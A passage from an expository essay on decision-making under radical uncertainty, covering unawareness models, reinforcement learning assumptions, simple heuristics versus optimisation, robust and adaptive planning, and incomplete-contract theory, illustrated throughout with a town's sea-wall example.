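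The detail matters because even the simplest insurance model requires estimates of how often an event occurs and how large the loss is likely to be when it does. An underwriter can work out the cost of contaminating a named district, but not the cost of an unspecified disaster. In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, repeating the exercise moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Under their assumptions about what the exercise costs, it gives better estimates than past losses alone. They acknowledge that it cannot remove the deeper uncertainty, since some events will remain unimagined.

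### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists call an engineer unaware of groundwater if it has never occurred to her. This differs from giving it a probability of zero, which means she has thought about it and dismissed it. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the usual models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness.

In these models an event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it happens in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini set three conditions for someone who is unaware of an event:

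1. She does not know the event, and she does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
3. She is also unaware of her own unawareness of it.

They added that she knows anything that is true in every state. Each condition is reasonable, but together they make unawareness impossible. Suppose the engineer is unaware of groundwater. By the third condition, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first condition then implies that she does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But by the second condition, she does not know of her unawareness in any state. Since this is true in every state, she must know that she does not know of it. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of groundwater, and the same argument applies to anything else.

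Weakening the last assumption does not help much. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that if we assume only that people know whatever follows from the other things they know, a person who is unaware of a single event knows nothing at all.

Giving everyone the same list of possible states makes it hard to describe consistently what someone is unaware of. In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided this problem by using a separate list for each level of awareness. For example, an engineer's list might omit groundwater, while the longer list of an economist studying her includes it. The economist can then describe the engineer consistently and predict what she will overlook, but this does not help the engineer find the missing state.

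### Probabilities after a discovery

Bayes's theorem has no rule for a state that joins the list late. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When ordinary updating rules out a state, the probabilities of the remaining states grow in proportion. Karni and Vierø have them shrink in proportion when a new state appears. If the new state receives a probability δ, each old probability *p*(*s*) becomes

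(1 − δ) × *p*(*s*)

If two states have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a newly discovered state receives 0.1, the old probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.36, so the first state is still one and a half times as probable as the second. Karni and Vierø derived this rule from conditions on preferences. The main idea is that a discovery should not change how a person ranks bets that concern only the old states.

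The rule does not determine the 0.1, which must come from evidence or judgement about the new state. It also assumes that a discovery gives no evidence about the old states, and the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that it sometimes does. Suppose the engineers discover that the land under the harbour is sinking and realise that their tide gauge has been sinking with it, so part of the rise they recorded was the gauge going down. They now have a new state to consider, and also a reason to think a severe rise in the sea itself is less likely than before, relative to a mild one.

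Binmore proposes that a person keep her old probabilities for the old events and give the new event a range instead of a single figure. The limits of the range depend on how that event relates to the old ones. Suppose groundwater can rise beneath the wall only if there is a severe rise in the sea, which has a probability of 0.1. The probability that groundwater rises is then between 0 and 0.1. If groundwater could also rise after a mild rise in the sea, the range is 0 to 1. Binmore would judge bets by an average of the two limits, which with equal weights is 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The first figure is informative, but the second reflects only a lack of information, and a council that used it would spend heavily on any newly suggested danger.

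Both proposals apply after the discovery. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover something they cannot yet describe. Such a person assigns a utility to the indescribable result based on whether she fears it or looks forward to it. This utility fills the blank cell in the table, but it reflects her attitude to the unknown, so she cannot use it to judge which wall would serve her better.

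### What a learning machine assumes

Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning has the same gap. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. The program tries to maximise the expected value of

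*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

where *R*₁ is the reward after the first step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 500 steps further on has a weight of about 0.007, so the program is almost indifferent to a disaster at that distance.

The usual model also assumes that the program will work in the same world it trained in, and that this world does not change. Training is often split into episodes that each start afresh, so a robot can wear out its motors to finish slightly sooner and lose nothing in the next episode. Engineers usually train a single program and then run many copies, so rare weather that would stop one self-driving car might stop hundreds on the same day. This danger never arises while the program trains alone.

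A state can be missing in a less obvious way than in the town's table. A driving program that works from camera images will accept any image, so its list of inputs is in a sense complete. But it was trained on only a tiny part of that list, and it is not guaranteed to respond sensibly to the rest. Lehman and colleagues mention cars that have trouble with traffic lights carried on the back of a trailer.

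Some researchers have extended the model to what they call Knightian uncertainty, but they mean ambiguity. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a program that chooses repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. The chance of a reward can change at every step, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The program picks the arm with the better worst case, so it chooses the second however often the first has paid out. The researchers supplied both ranges. Lehman and colleagues criticise nearly every extension of the standard model for still requiring a person to anticipate in numbers how the future might differ.

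Other programs are designed to detect cases that fit none of their existing categories. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025), a review, finds that most of them rely on rules of thumb, such as flagging a case when the program's confidence falls below a threshold. The program then needs a suitable response, which depends on the situation. Someone gathering food should leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone, even if it resembles edible ones, but a driver who stops for something unfamiliar on a motorway may make matters worse.

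Lehman and colleagues look to biological evolution for a better method. Engineers train one program on the problems they have collected and any others they can foresee, whereas evolution produces many different organisms and eliminates those that fail. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, spread through the American Great Lakes after arriving in ships' ballast water in the 1980s, although they had not adapted to those lakes in particular.

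The mussels show that an organism can cope with an environment its ancestors never lived in. But they are a selected example, because the species that died in the ballast tanks go unnoticed. Trilobites lasted for more than 200 million years and then became extinct. Evolution as a whole survives surprises by losing most of its lineages, and a town with only one sea wall cannot use that method. An engineer could run such a process in a simulator, where failures do little harm, but the simulator would have to produce surprises its author had not thought of.

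### The driving example

Lehman and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a self-driving car only in the United States and have it drive in Britain without further training. Human drivers regularly make this switch, if uncomfortably. Later that year the British company Wayve reported that its driving program, developed mainly in Britain, drove about as well in American conditions as in British ones after some 500 hours of additional American data.

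That is the company's own account, and the program did receive further training, so it does not refute the claim, but it does suggest that the gap between the two countries is narrower than the example implies. The example is also a weak one for radical uncertainty, because engineers know that the British drive on the left and can list most of the other differences before the car leaves the factory. A better test would be a change on the roads that the engineers had not anticipated and the training data did not cover.

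### Whether AI changes Knight's problem

Business scholars have debated a related question about entrepreneurs, whose profits Knight attributed to uncertainty that nobody can measure. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) divide this uncertainty into four connected problems: actor ignorance (roughly, entrepreneurs lack relevant knowledge), practical indeterminism (the results of their actions are not settled beforehand), agentic novelty (people create new things) and competitive recursion (competitors react to one another). Townsend and colleagues accept that AI improves prediction, but argue that each problem sets limits that computation cannot remove.

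The last problem is that a correct prediction can become wrong when people act on it. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a town has room for one more bakery. If five bakers use the program and all of them open shops, the town has four bakeries too many. A better program would not prevent this if all five bakers bought it.

*Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty* is a reply by Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024). Ramoglou, Yanto Chandra and Qian Jin develop the idea in *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, published in the Journal of Management Studies. Entrepreneurs used to think of a few ideas and then judge them. Text-generating programs can now suggest any number of ideas, including many that sound convincing but would fail. Entrepreneurs can be certain which ideas were real opportunities only after trying them, so Ramoglou and his co-authors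 conclude that AI makes Knight's problem worse.

A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose an entrepreneur recognises 80 per cent of good ideas and mistakenly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If she starts with 10 ideas, of which 2 are good, about two thirds of those she accepts will be good. If a program gives her 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, she will accept about 16 good ones and 98 bad ones, so only 14 per cent will be good. The share of good ideas among those she accepts falls because the program's ideas are assumed to be worse on average. If a fifth of them were good, the same proportion as in her original 10, it would not fall.

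Ramoglou and his co-authors recommend that machines generate ideas and people eliminate the bad ones, because they believe people have a more realistic sense of what is possible. They offer this as a proposal for others to test. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, are more hopeful about AI. They argue that it can support people at several stages of a decision, including scanning for problems and combining known elements into new options.

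The two sides are partly describing different tasks. A program can lengthen a list of ideas without knowing which of them will succeed, so Weiser and von Krogh's claim about listing ideas is compatible with Townsend and colleagues' claim about predicting success. The confusion also comes from inconsistent definitions. In *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research*, Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines and found no agreement on what "Knightian uncertainty" means.

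### New proofs and new possibilities

A machine that could never produce anything new could not add a missing state to a list. Felin and Holweg come close to claiming that machines have this limit in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, can only restate what people have already written, apart from an occasional fluke. People, in their view, form theories that go against the available data and then test them with experiments. The Wright brothers, for example, divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and so knew which data to collect.

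Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Most of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe. Asked about Galileo's claim that the earth moves round the sun, the model would label it a delusion, because it uses how often people have asserted something as its measure of truth.

Most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer. Galileo had also seen moons circling Jupiter through a telescope, while the imaginary model has only the texts, so the comparison mixes a difference in reasoning with a difference in evidence. Engineers also don't have to train a program by word frequency alone. They can reward it for answers that pass a test, and a proof passes a mathematical test however few people believe the theorem.

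The evidence has also changed since 2024. Felin and Holweg cited François Chollet's visual puzzles as a test of whether a program can solve problems unlike those in its training data. Later models have solved most of the original puzzles. Some programs also write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program that finds a checked proof of something nobody had proved before has done more than repeat its training data. Felin and Holweg allowed in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they considered unique to people.

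Felin and Holweg accept that AI has been a powerful aid in the natural sciences. Their examples include AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. But they point out that scientists chose the problem and defined what counted as success.

Finding a new proof is like finding a brilliant chess move, because the rules are fixed in advance. Given the axioms and rules of inference, a program could in principle print every possible proof in order of length and check each one. There are far too many to do this in practice, though better search partly overcomes the problem. Nobody has rules like these for what might happen to a town. A program could print every description of a future up to 1,000 words long, including those that mention groundwater, but no checker could pick out the descriptions that matter or supply their costs.

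Language models may still be useful to the council. Hydrologists have written about groundwater and sea walls, so a councillor who asks a model trained on their work what the plan has overlooked could well learn about this danger, which other people already know. A model's output might also combine known facts to identify a danger that nobody has described, much as a new proof combines known theorems, but someone would have to inspect the ground to check whether the danger is real.

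The council can estimate how many dangers are still missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams each list 40 dangers and 32 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every danger was equally easy to think of, there are about 40 × 40/32 = 50 dangers in total. Together the teams have found 48, so about two are missing. But two language models trained on much the same text are not independent. They will tend to overlook the same dangers, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

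## The view that simple and adaptable plans beat optimal ones

A council that suspects its list of dangers is incomplete still has to build something. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that people in this position look for an option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. They set a standard, consider options one at a time and take the first that meets it. Suppose the council wants a wall that will cost no more than 75 million whether the rise in sea level is mild or severe. It considers the low wall first and rejects it because that wall could cost 100 million. It then considers the high wall, which costs 50 million, and builds it without looking further. If the council had considered the staged wall before the high one, it would have built that instead, because the staged wall would cost at most 70 million.

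Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a set standard. It requires no probabilities or complete list of options, but the result depends on the standard and the order in which options turn up. Herbert Simon thought people had to work this way even on problems with a definite solution, such as chess, which is too large to search completely.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one as well as easier to use. Planners, many of them at the American research institute RAND, look for plans that do tolerably well in many possible futures and that people can change later.

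### How ignoring information can improve a prediction

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe a rule called take-the-best, which people can use to judge which of two cities is larger from clues such as whether a city has a football team in the top division.

1. Rank the clues by how often each one points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it.
2. Go down the list until you reach a clue on which the cities differ.
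3. Choose the city that this clue favours and ignore the remaining clues.

The usual alternative, multiple regression, weights every clue to fit past cases as closely as possible. Gigerenzer's group compared the methods in 20 studies, on subjects such as school dropout rates, and tested them on cases left out of the fitting. Regression fitted the old cases best, but take-the-best was more accurate on the new ones, although it used an average of 2.4 clues per decision compared with regression's 7.7. Tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each side, was also more accurate than regression on the new cases.

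Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth, averaging over all the samples of data it might have received. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation that no method can predict.

Suppose two streets flood in most years, and the true average damage is 9,000 a year in one and 11,000 in the other. Measured in thousands, each street's yearly damage has a variance of 16. An engineer can estimate each street's average from its own records, or use one joint average for both. The separate averages have no bias, and after *n* years their variance is 16/*n*. The joint average has a bias of 1 for each street, but it uses twice as many records, so its variance is 8/*n* if the streets flood independently.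 Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both methods, the expected squared error is 16/*n* for the separate averages and 1 + 8/*n* for the joint average.

| Years of records | Separate averages | Joint average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

With fewer than eight years of records, the engineer predicts better by treating the streets as identical, even if she knows they differ. But if the true averages were 5,000 and 15,000, the joint average would have a bias of 5,000 for each street, and separate averages would predict better even with only one year of records.

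Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern when they fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures in London. More flexible curves always came closer to the 30 readings, but beyond a moderate level of flexibility they predicted other days less accurately.

Engineers who train predictive models often penalise large weights, accepting some bias in return for less variance. But a model with more adjustable numbers, such as a very large neural network, does not always have more variance in practice. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that once a model is big enough to fit its training data perfectly, enlarging it further often reduces its errors on new cases.

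### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The best-known test of a simple rule comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among investments to get the best balance between average return and risk, if the investor knows each investment's average return and how the returns vary together. In practice, investors have to estimate these from past returns. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 versions of this approach with dividing the money equally among all *N* investments, a rule known as 1/*N*.

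"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 portfolio models with splitting money equally among the assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. No model consistently beat the equal split on Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the safe rate of interest, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The certainty equivalent is the safe return that the investor would find just as good as the portfolio's uncertain one, and turnover is the amount of trading.

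A 2006 draft of the paper *1/N* gives an example of how an estimation error can distort a portfolio. Two investments both have a true average return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and they move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9 per cent, the formula puts 635 per cent of her money into the first investment, financed by a 535 per cent bet against the second. Her true average return is still 8 per cent, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 26 per cent.

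DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much data the standard version of Markowitz's method would need before it could be expected to beat dividing money equally among the investments. For the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 investments and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes Gigerenzer, who popularised the result as a claim that optimisation needs "about five hundred years" of data, and finds the research behind it less clear-cut.

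The figure depends heavily on how well equal shares perform. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou (2023) derived a formula that gives 3,205 months for 25 investments if equal shares achieve 85 per cent of the best possible Sharpe ratio. At 50 per cent, it gives 433 months, or 36 years. They also proved that equal shares approach the best portfolio as the number of investments grows, provided a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out.

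DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark but did not recommend them. They expected optimisation to outperform equal shares when the investor has long records and few investments, and when the best portfolio is much better than an equally divided one.

Defenders of optimisation blame its poor results on the forecasts that researchers fed into it. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) restates the trio's 2010 argument that the unfavourable studies assumed the average returns of the past five years would continue. When Kritzman and his colleagues used "simple, sensible expectations" instead, optimised portfolios did better than equally weighted ones. They published the restatement through State Street, an investment firm with an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. It also means that someone has to supply the sensible expectations, because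 a short record of returns does not contain them.

Later studies have found strategies that beat equal shares in some cases but not all. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) cites two, proposed by Kirby and Ostdiek in 2012, that did so after trading costs. One estimates only each investment's volatility, and the other only its ratio of reward to risk. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison on six datasets with returns up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, but more strategies than before did so on some. Markowitz's basic method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares on one set of 24 investments, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industries.

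Recent work combines simple and optimised methods. Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate how many investments to hold, so that the investor has fewer quantities to estimate. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, study how to weight 13 forecasts of American share returns. They show that equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with the other forecasts is the same for every forecast. Their program blends equal and optimised weights according to how well each performed on past data. The resulting weights were nearly equal for forecasts one month ahead, while optimised weights did better for forecasts one and two years ahead.

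Optimising for the worst case also leads to equal shares when the probabilities cannot be trusted at all. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that the portfolio with the best worst-case outcome approaches equal shares as the range of permitted probabilities widens without limit. The paper adds that equal shares can beat a portfolio optimised using estimates and still be far from the true optimum.

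### A rule has to suit its surroundings

Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that no simple rule works well everywhere. In one artificial test with unrelated clues, take-the-best did worse than a version that accounted for overlaps between clues, but it did better in another test with a different structure. Someone therefore has to judge which rule suits the case, which can be as hard as building a complex model.

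Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a simple rule predicted flu more accurately than Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were due to flu. Google's engineers had trained their model on years when flu peaked in winter, and it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The simple rule was that each week's share would equal the previous week's. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google's model. However, a regression that used the same weekly figure did about as well, so much of the advantage probably came from using doctors' reports rather than from extreme simplicity.

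The same paper praises the historian Allan Lichtman, who forecasts American presidential elections by counting how many statements on a fixed list are true. He correctly predicted Donald Trump's victory in 2016 but wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. A rule's good record is also less impressive when people notice the rule only because of that record. If 100 forecasters each used a worthless rule that was right half the time, the chance that at least one would get nine or more of ten elections right is about 66 per cent.

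Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested whether too much analysis can also worsen language models' answers. Models often answer better if they first write out intermediate steps. Bogdan gave seven models 45 questions and varied how much reasoning they wrote. On questions he classed as Knightian, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by an estimated 17 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 26. There was no such loss on comparable questions with definite answers.

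The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, uncertain in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The result is therefore weak evidence about the systems people are most likely to trust with important decisions. The scores for open-ended dilemmas also depend on what the marker counts as a good answer. Bogdan's theory may prove more useful than the experiment. He argues that someone unsure how far to trust her own evidence does best to stop after a limited number of clues, and that under a further condition she will make the same choices as take-the-best. If he is right, a Bayesian could also recommend that rule.

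Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast a tin can with an aircraft's flight controls. A manufacturer can prove that no other can of the same volume uses less tin, but nobody can prove that a control system is the best for every condition it will meet. Their argument is about large worlds, yet the tests of take-the-best and equal shares used known lists of possible answers and thousands of recorded results. These tests show that simple rules can cope with scarce data and changing proportions, but not that they protect against a danger missing from the list.

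### Testing a plan against many futures

RAND's planners work on what they call deep uncertainty. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), this means that the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. It covers ambiguity and part of radical uncertainty. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method that uses computers "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". The town could apply it to the staged wall as follows:

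1. The council proposes a plan and says what would count as failure, such as a total cost above 75 million.
2. Analysts choose the uncertain quantities, here the rise in sea level, the price of building work and the time needed to raise the wall. A computer simulates the plan in 1,000 combinations of these. Suppose the plan fails in 180.
3. A program searches for conditions that the failures share. Suppose it finds that 160 of them are among the 200 futures in which the sea rises by more than 80 centimetres and raising the wall takes more than eight years.
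4. The council revises the plan to deal with this weakness, perhaps by spending 2 million now on land and planning permission so that builders can raise the wall faster. The analysts run the simulations again and compare the plans.

The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, not to match how often each would occur, so the 180 failures do not mean that the plan has an 18 per cent chance of failing. They consider probability only at the end, when they judge whether the dangerous futures are likely enough to justify preparing early. If early preparation costs 2 million and saves an average of 40 million in the 200 dangerous futures and nothing in the others, it is worthwhile when those 200 futures have a combined probability above 5 per cent.

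Analysts can also record several results separately, such as cost, damage to the beach and the number of homes at risk. The council can then see what each plan sacrifices before it has to choose, without first combining the results into one score. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still presents the method as an analysis of many scenarios and objectives.

A companion chapter, also called *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes how seven American states used the method to plan for the Colorado River. For a study published in 2012, analysts tested the river's existing management in more than 20,000 simulated futures. They found that Lake Mead, the main reservoir on the lower river, risked falling to a critical level when the river's long-term flow averaged less than about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year and its driest eight years averaged less than about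 16. The first figure was close to the river's average over the previous century, so even a slightly drier future could put the lake at risk. Conservation, water recycling and other measures reduced the number of futures in which this happened, but not to zero. In August 2021, after two dry decades, the federal government declared the first official shortage on the lower river. Although the study had identified the danger, the states still had to agree on who would use less water.

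### Plans with triggers

An adaptive pathway is a plan that states in advance when to change course. Planners list the actions they might take and estimate the conditions under which each would stop being adequate. They then choose what to monitor and set a trigger, the reading at which work on the next action must begin.

Suppose the town's staged wall is adequate until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, and raising the wall takes 12 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the council must start work when the rise reaches 18 centimetres. At 2 centimetres a year, it must start when the rise reaches 6 centimetres. The council therefore still needs a forecast of the rate, but only for the next 12 years instead of the whole century.

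London's flood defences follow a plan of this type, Thames Estuary 2100, which the British government approved in 2012. The Environment Agency monitors sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and reviews the plan regularly. The original plan allowed until 2065 to raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect central London. In response to the monitoring, the agency brought the deadline forward to 2050 after its first ten-year review. It is too early to tell whether the plan will cost less, or prevent more flooding, than a fixed one would have.

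### What it is worth to wait

If analysts know the costs in each state, they can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. With the town's original costs and an assumed 0.4 chance of a severe rise, the staged wall has the lowest expected cost if the council has to choose today, at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40 million.

If the council can wait ten years, it will know from the tide record which rise is coming. It would then build the low wall for a mild rise and the high wall for a severe one, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 million. Ignoring interest, waiting is worth 14 million, so the council should wait if it expects less than that in extra flood damage in the meantime.

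Waiting is worth less if the record is less reliable. If the record is right only 80 per cent of the time, it will indicate a severe rise with probability 0.44, in which case the council will build the high wall for 50 million. Otherwise it will build the low wall, at an expected cost of 22.9 million, which includes the risk that the record is wrong. The overall expected cost is 34.8 million, so waiting is worth only 5.2 million.

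Economists call this kind of gain an option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to building on wild land, which a developer can postpone but not undo. An optimiser can account for option value if its model includes the later decision. In such cases the mistake is to treat a sequence of choices as a single one, not to optimise.

Flexibility may also help in futures nobody has listed. If the town keeps the land behind its wall empty, it will have room for drains or a flood defence that nobody has invented yet. The council cannot calculate this benefit, so it has to judge how much rent to give up for it. But delay can also remove options, since a flood in the third year could destroy the harbour the wall was meant to protect.

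### What the simulations leave out

Robust planning depends on algorithms, since nobody could simulate thousands of futures or search them for patterns by hand. A program could also read the tide gauges and order the next stage of the wall when the sea reached the trigger level. People still choose the plans, the uncertain quantities and their ranges, and the definition of failure.

Those choices limit what the computer can find. If the analysts leave out groundwater, more simulations will not reveal it. Triggers have the same limit. If groundwater floods the streets while the sea is still below 18 centimetres, the plan has no instruction for it, and somebody has to decide what to do.

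## The view that gaps should be filled later by whoever holds the authority

If groundwater rises behind a sea wall and the plans didn't account for it, the council, the builder and the insurer may disagree about what to do. Contract theorists, the economists who study agreements, suggest settling beforehand which of them will decide. The parties can do this without knowing what will go wrong. But they still need a reason to choose one party over another, and contract theorists disagree about how much of the future the parties must foresee to have such a reason.

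### Taking orders within limits

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares two ways of hiring someone. Under a sales contract, the two sides agree on the task and the price at the outset. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within agreed limits.

Suppose a council wants to hire an engineer for next year, which is equally likely to be dry or wet. The engineer will accept any wage that covers his average cost in effort and danger. The figures are in thousands.

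| Task | Value in a dry year | Value in a wet year | Cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the wall | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Clear the drains | 20 | 120 | 50 |
| Dive under the harbour gates | 0 | 130 | 90 |

The best sales contract is for repairing the wall, which is worth 70 on average and costs 30, a gain of 40. An employment contract that allows the first two tasks lets the council order repairs in a dry year and drain clearing in a wet one. The work is then worth 110 on average for a wage of 40, a gain of 70. If the council already knew the year would be dry, the two contracts would be equally good.

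The example also shows why an employer may want limits on its own authority. If the contract allowed diving, the council would order it in every wet year, because the wage is fixed and diving is worth 10 more than clearing drains. The engineer would foresee this and ask for a wage of 60. The work would be worth 115 on average, so the council's gain would fall to 55, and the council would gain more by promising never to order a dive.

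The council in this example can list every task and knows the odds, so it faces risk rather than radical uncertainty. But the same contract also helps with a task nobody listed. If the engineer has agreed to do any ordinary repair or drainage work, the council can send him to pump out groundwater without renegotiating.

The council could also wait to see the weather and then hire someone for a single task. Raith (2023), in *Approach to the Labor Boundaries of the Firm*, builds on Simon's theory and compares employment with this alternative, called sequential spot contracting. In the example, spot contracting also produces a gain of 70 if engineers charge only what the work costs them. In a flood, however, the one engineer who knows the town's drains could demand almost 120 to clear them.

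Most people in a modern economy work as employees, and Simon (1991) asked why they are not independent contractors instead. The economist Oliver Williamson had offered an answer in 1975, using Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people try to act rationally but have limited knowledge and ability to calculate. Williamson argued that firms cannot write complete contracts with each other because people cannot foresee everything, and cannot rely on a general promise to behave reasonably because not everyone is trustworthy, so every surprise gives somebody a chance to haggle. Inside a firm, a manager can settle the matter with an order.

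### Who should own the coal mine

In the summer of 1983, Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman spent ten days trying to work out why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that they made progress once they assumed the contract would leave things out and asked who "has the right to decide about the missing things". They called this right residual control and identified it with ownership. The owner of an asset may use it in any way that no contract or law rules out. Grossman and Hart published the theory in 1986, and Hart extended it with John Moore in 1990.

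In Hart's example, a power plant and the coal mine next to it sign a long-term contract covering the quantity, quality and price of coal, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to deliver it. In what economists call *hold-up*, the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant.

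The plant can foresee this, so it may avoid depending on the mine. Suppose it could spend 30 million on a boiler designed for this mine's coal, which would add 50 million to the value of their trade. A court cannot tell whether a boiler suits the coal, so the contract cannot require one. Once the plant had paid for the boiler, the two sides would bargain over the 50 million and split it equally. The plant would receive only 25 million for its 30 million investment, so it does not invest, and the two firms together miss a gain of 20 million.

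If the plant owned the mine, it could replace a manager who refused to cooperate. Suppose it could earn 40 of the 50 million with a replacement. It would then have to bargain with the present manager only over the remaining 10 million. It would receive 40 + 5 = 45 million, so it would invest.

| Owner of the mine | What the plant can realise alone | What the plant receives | Profit after paying 30 |
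|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 0 | 25 | −5 |
| The plant | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| The plant, but nobody else can run the mine | 0 | 25 | −5 |

Tirole's (1999) survey of the field, *Incomplete Contracts*, uses a different bargaining rule, under which the owner's option of proceeding alone matters only if it is worth more than an equal share. The plant would then receive 40 million in the second case, which is still enough to make it invest.

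The last row shows that owning the mine is useless if the plant depends on the manager herself. Ronald Coase and Williamson saw authority over people as the distinguishing feature of a firm. In Grossman and Hart's theory, ownership gives authority over things, and people obey the owner only because they need those things to do their work.

Buying the mine also has a cost. Suppose its manager could save 16 million by putting 10 million of her own money and effort into a better way of running it. As the owner, she would keep the whole saving. As an employee, she would need permission, and her boss could demand half the saving in return. She would get 8 million for 10, so she would drop the idea, and the firms together would lose 6 million. The merger would still be worthwhile, because they gain 20 million from the boiler. If her idea cost 30 million and saved 55, she would also drop it as an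 employee, but the loss of 25 million would exceed the gain from the boiler and be a reason to keep the firms separate.

Hart and Moore concluded that assets which are useful only together should have the same owner, and that indispensable people should own the assets they work with. Tirole explains the first rule with an invention that needs two machines. If each machine belongs to a different person, the inventor must bargain with both and may get only a third of the invention's value, instead of the half she would get if one person owned both machines.

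Grossman and Hart, unlike Williamson, assume that both sides can see what the contract left out and always agree through bargaining on the best use of the assets. The only loss comes from investments that people decide not to make. If a court could check the boiler, ownership would not matter, because the mine could pay the plant 10 million in advance to install it and both would gain.

Control can also change hands. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton argued that a manager should often run a firm while it does well and an investor should take over when it does badly, since the manager may keep a failing firm open to save her job. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found similar terms in venture capital contracts, such as a clause that gives the investor control of the board if earnings fall below a stated level. Such a clause resembles the triggers in adaptive plans, except that it changes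 who decides instead of what they do.

### A contract for something nobody can describe

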